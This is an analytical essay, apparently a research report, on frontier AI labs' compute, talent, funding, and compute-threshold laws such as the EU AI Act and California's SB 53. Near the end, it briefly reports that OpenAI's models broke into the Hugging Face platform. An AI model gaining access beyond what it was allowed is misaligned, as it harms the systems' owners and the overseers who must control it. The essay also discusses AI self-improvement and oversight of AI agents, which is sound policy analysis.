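Carbon had the best score on four of the index's nine tests but lost the overall lead within three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Neon a score of 61, one point above Carbon's updated score. Only the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks.

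### DeepMind's explanation for Gemini 4

Google DeepMind partly credited compute for the recovery. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research and development from AI itself. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score on its internal capability index to more compute and organisational investment.

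DeepMind can explain Argon's score better than outsiders can, because it knows how much compute each of its models took and which experiments worked. But its explanation combines two causes. Organisational investment could include more researchers, better coordination or higher priority within Google, all of which might also have helped DeepMind get more from its chips. To separate the causes, outsiders would need to know the training compute of Argon and earlier Gemini models. They could then compare the gain in score with the roughly 3 points that doubling compute adds on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

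The purpose of the statement is another reason for caution. A safety report is meant to assess whether AI is dangerously speeding up its own development, so compute is a more reassuring explanation than self-improvement. In product announcements, companies have an incentive to emphasize self-improvement instead. When Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, it said that AI agents running in long loops had "further accelerated" the model's development.

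Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement more credit in November, when he told the Financial Times that it was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two accounts may be compatible, because the October report covered Argon and the interview also covered the three models that followed. AI could also have helped a good deal with some tasks without greatly speeding up the whole process.

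The effects of more compute and more self-improvement are also hard to separate, because self-improvement itself requires compute. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents now control part of the compute used to develop future Gemini models. DeepMind's statement is therefore good evidence that the lab found extra compute useful, but weak evidence that compute was the main reason it caught up.

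### Microsoft's MAI and Amazon's Nova

Microsoft and Amazon put far more of their effort into supplying other labs. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In 2024 it formed a new AI division under Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind. The division released its first large language model trained entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. Microsoft said it had trained the model on about 15,000 H100s, less than a sixth of the number xAI used for Grok 3, which had come out six months earlier. MAI-1-preview started in 13th place on LMArena.

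Microsoft used most of its chips for work other than training its own models. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, running OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers took about 425,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 28 times the number of chips Microsoft had used to train its MAI-1-preview model. The estimate doesn't include the chips OpenAI rented from Microsoft.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also restricted its own research. The agreement reportedly capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. If so, Microsoft could have been unable to compete at the frontier even with plenty of idle chips. In October 2025, the two companies revised the agreement to let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence independently.

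Amazon released its first Nova models in December 2024, after an earlier family called Titan. It said it trained them on its own Trainium chips and Nvidia A100s and H100s, but did not say how many chips it used or for how long, so their training compute is unknown. Less than two weeks before the release, Amazon doubled its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion. By the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus alone gave Anthropic nearly as much compute as xAI had in total.

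Neither Microsoft nor Amazon had a leading model in October 2026. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, no model from either company can have scored above 50, and none had the best result on any of the nine tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged both companies' efforts less mature than Google's or Meta's, although it thought they might have a lot of compute by then.

These results are weak evidence about what either company could do with all its chips. Meta's Llama 4 is a better test of whether chips are sufficient, because Meta gave its researchers a large cluster and the model still did badly. Microsoft and Amazon earn money from the leading labs without building the best model themselves. If one of their own models fails, they can still sell customers access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

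### The power of suppliers

A lab that rents its chips depends on companies that may prefer to use them for their own models. Contracts limit this risk for existing capacity, but a lab also needs new capacity every year. The scaling law implies that a lab that got no new capacity for a year would lose about half a year of progress, even if its supplier honoured every existing contract.

Large labs also have some power over their suppliers. The investor Tunguz reports that Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in contracted future revenue in early 2026, with 45% of it from OpenAI. That share is about $281 billion, more than Google Cloud's total backlog of $240 billion at the time. Microsoft would risk a large part of its cloud business if it tried to withhold chips from OpenAI.

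Labs can also make suppliers compete for their business. OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. But switching suppliers takes work, because software written for Nvidia chips has to be changed to run efficiently on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A small lab has less money for these changes and fewer suppliers eager for its business.

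Google has so far chosen to supply its rivals generously. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was asked why it sold compute to Anthropic even though Anthropic competes with Gemini, and he said this was natural for a "platform company". In August, FutureSearch estimated a 33% chance that Anthropic's spending on Google Cloud would exceed Gemini's revenue before 2028. If that happens, Google will have a strong financial reason to keep supplying Anthropic, even when its own researchers want the chips.

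## Labs founded on talent

Investors and chip suppliers sometimes back a start-up mainly because of who founded it. Inflection, Mistral, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) all began with senior people from leading labs, and each has raised more than $1 billion. None had a model among the leaders on the Intelligence Index in late 2026. This is limited evidence against the importance of talent, because only Inflection, and Mistral in roughly its first year, clearly tried to match the leaders' general-purpose models.

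### Inflection and Mistral

Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both from DeepMind, founded Inflection in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman. In June 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 GPUs. It had about 70 employees. Suleyman later ran Microsoft's AI division.

Inflection released a chatbot, Pi, in 2023 and its best model, Inflection-2.5, in March 2024. The company reported that the model averaged 94% of GPT-4's scores with 40% of the training compute. GPT-4 was a year old by then. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls sixfold a year, a lab with ordinary up-to-date methods could have matched GPT-4 with about 17% of its training compute, so Inflection's 40% was not especially efficient for its time.

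Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Pi was free and had about a million daily users, so Inflection had no obvious way to pay for the much larger models that would have come next. The move didn't immediately give Suleyman's team more chips for training, since Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on fewer H100s than Inflection had planned to have. The rest of Inflection turned to AI systems for businesses, and its new chief executive said in November 2024 that it had stopped competing to build the next generation of models.

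Mistral's three founders had unusually relevant experience when they started the company in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch had co-written the 2022 DeepMind paper that corrected OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model. They raised €105 million within weeks. That December they released Mixtral, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most of the tests Mistral reported. In February 2024 they released Mistral Large, which Mistral ranked second to GPT-4 among models that developers could buy access to. Mistral had come close to the frontier in less than a year, with a small fraction of OpenAI's money.

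Mistral didn't stay at the frontier. When Mistral Large 3 was released in December 2025, it entered LMArena, which ranks models by user votes, in second place among open-weight models without reasoning, but by then almost all the leading models used reasoning. Mistral had trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s. DeepSeek had trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s a year earlier, so the size of the final training cluster can't explain why Chinese labs overtook Mistral. A shortage of compute for research might explain it, but Mistral hasn't published how much it has.

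By September 2025 Mistral had raised about €2.8 billion, including some debt, and was planning a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Much of its business comes from smaller and specialised models, and from European companies and governments that want to control where their AI runs. In October 2026, any Mistral model on version 5 of the Intelligence Index must have scored 50 or less, while the leader scored 58.

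### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. Her co-founders included John Schulman, who had co-founded OpenAI and led the development of PPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later simplified. By July 2025 the company had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to an encyclopedia article, *Thinking Machines Lab*. Its first product, Tinker, lets developers fine-tune open-weight models without managing their own cluster.

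The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters on each token and was initially trained on 45 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and slightly more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. At the H800 prices used earlier for Zhipu's training runs, it would cost about $24 million, a little over 1% of the $2 billion, so the company could have afforded a much larger run.

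Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, the highest of any open-weight model from an American lab, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). Two days later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57. Sebastian Raschka notes that Inkling's post-training began with synthetic data from open-weight models, including the earlier Kimi K2.5, though most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning.

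Two weeks after Inkling, the company released a smaller version that uses 12 billion parameters on each token. It scored 40, one point from Inkling's score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). If both models were trained on the same amount of text, Inkling took 3.4 times as much compute, equivalent to about four and a half months of progress under the scaling law. The small gap suggests that Thinking Machines either got little from Inkling's extra size or improved its methods between the two models.

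Thinking Machines Lab's methods improved quickly after that. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the new model scored 31 on version 5 of the index in November, and attributes this to more efficient initial training and a large reinforcement learning run. The first Inkling Small scores only 10 on the current version at its High effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small*. The new model scored about the same as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but less than half as high as Claude Fable 5.2. Later that month the company released Inkling 2 Mini, which can run on a laptop.

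Thinking Machines wasn't aiming for first place, so these scores don't show that it failed to reach the frontier. At the launch, the company said Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today" and recommended it as a base for customisation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also describes customisation as the current focus, but adds that the company was already training more powerful successors. Its resources may partly explain this focus, since a company that can't win on benchmarks has a good reason to choose another goal.

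Those resources may soon grow. NVIDIA has invested in Thinking Machines and agreed to a partnership to deploy at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, using a gigawatt for a year would cost about $16 billion. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the company was discussing a funding round of $1 billion or more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. Thinking Machines couldn't pay for the full gigawatt without far more investment or revenue.

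### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with the OpenAI researcher Daniel Levy and the investor Daniel Gross, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Few researchers have a stronger record than Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and contributed to the GPT models. NVIDIA (2026) also credits him with leading the research behind OpenAI's o1.

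SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no revenue, and in its first two years it published no research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In a November 2025 interview that the report summarises, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought more compute would still improve models but that the next fundamental advance would have to come from research.

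In the same interview, Sutskever argued that research doesn't need the largest clusters. AlexNet took two chips, and the original Transformer took at most 64. He also said that SSI was closer to the big labs in research compute than its total suggested, because the big labs use so many chips to serve customers. That explains only part of the gap, since OpenAI expected to spend $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025, three times as much as SSI had ever raised.

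By July 2026 SSI had announced an investment from Nvidia that would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, and said its research was now worth scaling. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes Levy: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer." So SSI was betting that a lab can find a new method with few chips, which fits Barnett's evidence that many important innovations began with small experiments. But it still expected to need many chips to turn the method into a powerful model.

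Neither SSI nor Nvidia disclosed the amount of Nvidia's investment. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at about $5 billion and suggests that SSI will spend much of it on Nvidia chips. In August Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said its first model was days away. Rumours followed that the model could keep learning after training by updating its own parameters as it read. SSI appears not to have released a model by early December, and the rumours are not good evidence that it has built one that can learn this way.

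Globes suggests that such a model would reduce the advantage of scale, but it could also need more compute to run. Reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so a model that learned from everything it read could need about three times as many operations for the same text.

### Which labs tested the limits of talent

Comparing the labs' announced plans with OpenAI's fleet requires some assumptions. Mistral's figure counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. SSI's figure assumes the lab spends all of the reported $5 billion in one year at $2 per H100-hour. Thinking Machines' figure assumes the same computing power per watt as OpenAI had in 2025, which is probably too low for newer chips.

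| Lab | H100-equivalents | OpenAI's fleet | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, 2023 plan | 22,000 | 100,000 (end of 2023) | 22% |
| Mistral, 2025 plan | 45,000 | 1.7 million (end of 2025) | 3% |
| SSI, July 2026 deal | up to 285,000 | 4.5 million (end of 2026) | 6% |
| Thinking Machines, from 2027 | 900,000 or more | 4.5 million (end of 2026) | 20% |

Inflection is the clearest case of a lab that tried to reach the frontier and failed. It had excellent researchers and planned to have about a fifth as many chips as OpenAI, but its best model only approached one that OpenAI had released a year earlier. Mistral also tried, but fell behind as the leaders spent more. Thinking Machines hasn't yet made a serious attempt. SSI is attempting something more ambitious than a competitive chatbot, but outsiders can't judge its progress without a model to test.

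None of these labs has combined a top research team with a cluster as large as the leaders', so it is unclear from their results how much of the remaining gap more chips would close. Still, Mistral's early success shows that a small, expert team can get close to the frontier quickly, at least when reaching it is cheap enough.

### Why researchers and chips end up together

According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic make around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI guesses that this pay gap is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the US.

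Pay explains less about the American start-ups. SSI has just over 50 employees, and paying each $350,000 would cost less than $20 million a year. A well-funded start-up can afford that far more easily than as many chips as the leading labs have. It can also offer shares that may become very valuable, though Meta showed in 2025 that a rich company can outbid almost anyone for a few senior researchers.

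Start-ups find it harder to offer researchers enough compute for their experiments. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, said a Meta researcher he tried to hire told him to come back when he had 10,000 H100s. Researchers also care about how much of a lab's compute their team gets. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, complained when he resigned in 2024 that his team had struggled to get compute. He then joined Anthropic, which had less compute in total.

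People with proven skills can leave a start-up as easily as they joined it. Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025, after SSI reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Thinking Machines co-founder Andrew Tulloch also went to Meta that year, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Epoch AI notes that researchers also move to start-ups, including from OpenAI to Mistral.

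Talent also attracts compute. Nvidia invested in SSI after seeing some of its unpublished research. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* cites Financial Times reporting that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a new lab with 43 staff. Because talent and compute attract each other, anyone comparing labs' chips and models will probably attribute to compute some of what the researchers contributed.

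### Anthropic's start in 2021

Anthropic is the best evidence that a small group can leave one lab with enough knowledge to build another at the frontier. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees, including Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and researchers who had written OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

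They also started when frontier models cost far less to train. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. An outside estimate put that run at $4.6 million at 2020 cloud prices. Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 1,600 times as much compute and cost about 100 times as much, by Epoch AI's estimates.

The cost of matching a leader's whole cluster rose even more. In 2020 Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 chips. If all of them were V100s, the kind used for GPT-3, renting them for a year would have cost $131 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, the rate behind the $4.6 million estimate. Anthropic's first funding round, $124 million, would have almost covered that. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first round, 16 times as much, but that would have covered only an eighth of OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025.

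Anthropic's founders couldn't rely on their knowledge alone for long either. The company raised another $580 million in 2022 and took large investments from Google and Amazon the following year. Later founders may have less of a head start, because the leading labs now copy one another quickly. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Departing researchers' knowledge also goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a lab still using last year's methods needs six times as many chips as a rival that has kept up.

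## How many developers can compete and be overseen

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about 400 times what Anthropic raised in its first funding round in 2021. Few companies can afford that, which limits how many can lead and could make the leaders easier for governments to oversee. But models a year behind the frontier get cheaper very quickly, and laws that use training compute to decide which developers to cover already miss some strong models.

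### Who can pay for the frontier

Anthropic's bill isn't much smaller than OpenAI's. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates its spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion a year. Both labs rent their chips, so suppliers and lenders bear the upfront cost, which is much larger. Judging by the loans behind Anthropic's expansion, a gigawatt of chips and data centres costs up to $45 billion. At that price, the 5 to 6 gigawatts that forecasters expected each lab to have by the end of 2026 would cost $225 billion to $270 billion to build.

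Epoch AI concludes from these loans that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading labs' growth. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, describe the loan for Google's chips as the start of a programme to support more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs through 2028. They name Anthropic and OpenAI as the labs, so easy credit may do more to expand today's leaders than to create new ones.

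About seven companies outside China can pay $30 billion to $50 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic can do it with revenue and outside funding, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon with profits from their other businesses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies this year. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was investing in AI at a rate of about $31 billion a year in early 2026, though it now rents out much of its hardware.

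Microsoft and Amazon may not want to pay. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the chief executives of both companies have said they are comfortable with others taking the lead. He adds that this is easier to say when each company has large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The remaining five are the five that had the most compute at the end of 2025, and only three of them had leading models in late 2026.

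Large Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba might be able to afford to compete at the frontier, but not from their AI earnings alone. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Export controls also limit which chips they can buy. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

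### The leading labs' share of the world's chips

The field could narrow further if the leaders begin to use up the supply of chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were running. Epoch AI's median estimates, published in September, add up to 6.1 million for the five big labs, or 38% to 51% of the running chips. OpenAI and Anthropic alone used 2.9 million, or 18% to 24%.

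In May 2026 Epoch AI worked through what would happen if two labs with 20% of the world's compute quadrupled their chips every year while the world's total tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the result depends heavily on how fast the world's supply grows. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A newer measure suggests slower growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match it.

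| Yearly growth of world compute | Time for the two labs to go from 20% to 40% | Their share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 3.6 years | 52% |
| 3 times (Epoch AI's example) | 2.4 years | 84% |
| 2.5 times | 1.5 years | 100% (after 3.4 years) |

If the five labs started with a combined 38% of the world's compute and each quadrupled its own every year, they would hold all of it in a little over three years, even if the world's total tripled annually. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI estimates that continued fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

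This kind of slowdown would affect the leaders first. A lab with 1% of the world's chips could keep growing a third faster than the total for 16 years. So the limit could help a smaller rival catch up, unless the leaders outbid it for scarce chips.

### The falling price of last year's capability

Matching the frontier of a year or two ago now costs far less than it did then. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

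The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra, until competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the price decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

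These prices are for using a model, but a developer also has to train one. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 cost $490 million in 2025. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, training a model with the same capability would cost about $82 million after one year and $14 million after two. An older forecast from CNAS, a Washington think tank, was that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, the training would cost about $120 million after one year and $31 million after two. Dozens of companies could afford the training at either rate, although the research before the final run would probably cost several times more. CNAS expected this pattern, with a few companies at the frontier and older capabilities spreading rapidly.

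Many developers don't need to train a model, because they can download one. *The Epoch Brief* reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

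The four-month lag understates how far behind the open models are. By the scaling law, an 8-point gap corresponds to about a sevenfold difference in training compute. At the frontier's earlier pace, that gap would have equalled a seven-month lag, but the frontier has been moving faster and now covers the same gap in less time. A company that needs the best coding model this month still has only two or three labs to choose from.

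### Laws that use training compute

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models need the most scrutiny. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

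The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can apply to models a company never releases, so keeping a model private may not avoid the law.

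The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated this October. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the main changes, which postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 and ban systems that produce certain sexual content. None of the changes it describes alters the compute line.

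California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU AI Act's, and counts the original training plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish basic information about their new frontier models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

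The US has no federal equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. As of early December 2026, Congress had considered several proposals on frontier AI but passed none. In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a possible federal law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how far AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

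Training a model past either existing compute threshold is cheap by frontier standards. At the prices used earlier for Zhipu's training runs, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $220 million. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the number is surely higher now.

Far fewer models are known to be above 10²⁶. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are the clearest cases among those with public estimates, though the best models of late 2026 are probably above it too. All seven companies that can afford to train frontier models have enough revenue to meet California's second test, but it isn't clear that all of them have crossed the compute threshold. SB 53's full duties therefore probably apply to between three and seven American companies.

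### Models the laws miss

Estimates for recent models show where the two lines fall. Those for Kimi K3, Inkling, Maverick and the two V4 models cover only initial training, and the K3 estimate assumes 33 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2.2–5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6–7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
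| Kimi K3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

These compute-threshold laws handle efficient models such as DeepSeek's V4-Flash badly. V4-Flash was trained with a quarter of the compute that would reach the European threshold, yet its reasoning was comparable to GPT-5.2's in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just below that threshold, and further training with 3% of the compute used in its initial run would put it over. GPT-5 was probably below California's threshold when it was OpenAI's best model, although the law could still cover OpenAI because of its other models.

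Maverick falls below the European threshold only because its compute figure excludes the training of its teacher model, Behemoth. Including that training would bring the total to more than five times the threshold. When the teacher belongs to a competitor, as Anthropic alleges of several Chinese labs, the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took to train.

Reasoning training raises a different problem, which Epoch AI discussed in a 2025 article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google's models are subject to these laws. OpenAI probably built o1 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. This likely took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training, but o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer. A model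 with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of initial training could go through the same process and its total would still be below 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Three objections to counting compute

That example illustrates the article's first objection, that some uses of compute improve a model much more than others. A simple total counts an operation used for reasoning training the same as one used for initial training. This objection was strongest when reasoning training was new and used very little compute. Once a lab uses as much compute for it as for initial training, as xAI did with Grok 4, the total at least increases substantially.

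Epoch AI also objects that labs use a lot of compute outside the two stages that regulators usually count, such as for distillation and for generating synthetic data. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its initial training. The AI Act counts this compute, but Biden's order didn't. Neither approach fits newer practices well, such as Moonshot's use of models to build whole training environments for Kimi K2. Labs also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited reward models for part of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the usual totals leave out the compute for them.

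The last objection is that a model can become more capable after training. With a web browser, a coding environment or more time to think, it can do things that it couldn't do alone. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a much more capable programmer without any additional training. No way of counting training compute can account for these gains, because the user or another company may add the tools later. A regulator can only deal with this by testing models with good tools and retesting them as the tools improve.

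### Better uses of a compute line

Despite these objections, Epoch AI doesn't recommend abandoning compute as a measure. A lab decides roughly how much compute to use before training begins, whereas benchmark scores don't exist until it has built the model. An auditor can also check the amount afterwards, and the figure is comparable between companies. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute.

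Compute could therefore serve as a first filter that selects models for testing, with the test results determining what happens next. Missing a dangerous model is a worse error than testing a harmless one unnecessarily. The Commission can add models that the filter misses, but only if it notices them.

Updating the compute threshold is hard because two reasonable aims require moving it in opposite directions. If the aim is to catch a fixed level of capability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. At sixfold progress a year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take only about 3 × 10²³ after two years, and a threshold lowered to match would soon cover many small developers. If the aim is to catch only the leading developers, the threshold has to rise as their training runs grow. With fivefold growth a year, it would reach 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after the same two years, and capabilities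 that had worried lawmakers would go unchecked.

Epoch AI points out that periodic updates would be enough if improvements had been limited to initial training. These updates can't fully correct for new training stages whose effects nobody can yet measure well.

A rule aimed at companies avoids many of these problems. Suppose it applied to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic spent far more than that in 2025, so the rule would apply to all their models, including distilled and unreleased ones. MiniMax and Zhipu would be exempt because their disclosed budgets were far below the threshold. DeepSeek might also be exempt, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to cover every strong model.

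California's revenue test is a rough version of such a rule, but revenue can be a poor measure of a lab's resources. Safe Superintelligence had no revenue while it was raising billions of dollars, so it could cross the compute threshold and still not have to publish a safety plan.

Regulators need to know what is happening inside AI companies, as well as which companies to watch. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Yicai reports. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI does, how well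 they oversee AI agents and how they divide their compute. Outside evaluators would need to check those figures, since each lab would be reporting on itself.

Tracking chips is a good way to find frontier labs but a poor way to find every model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training with that much compute takes about 5,000 H100s for three months, or 0.03% of the 16 million that may have been running at the end of 2025. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP takes 0.3%. A company with a million chips is much easier to find than one using so few.

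### Slowing the leaders down

If only a few labs can lead, a slowdown needs only a few companies to agree. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The statement said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had objected two days earlier.

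Anthropic then delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wrote that the initial training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

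He has a point about Anthropic's position in the race. By the scaling law, six weeks of frontier progress is worth about as much as a third of a lab's training compute. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

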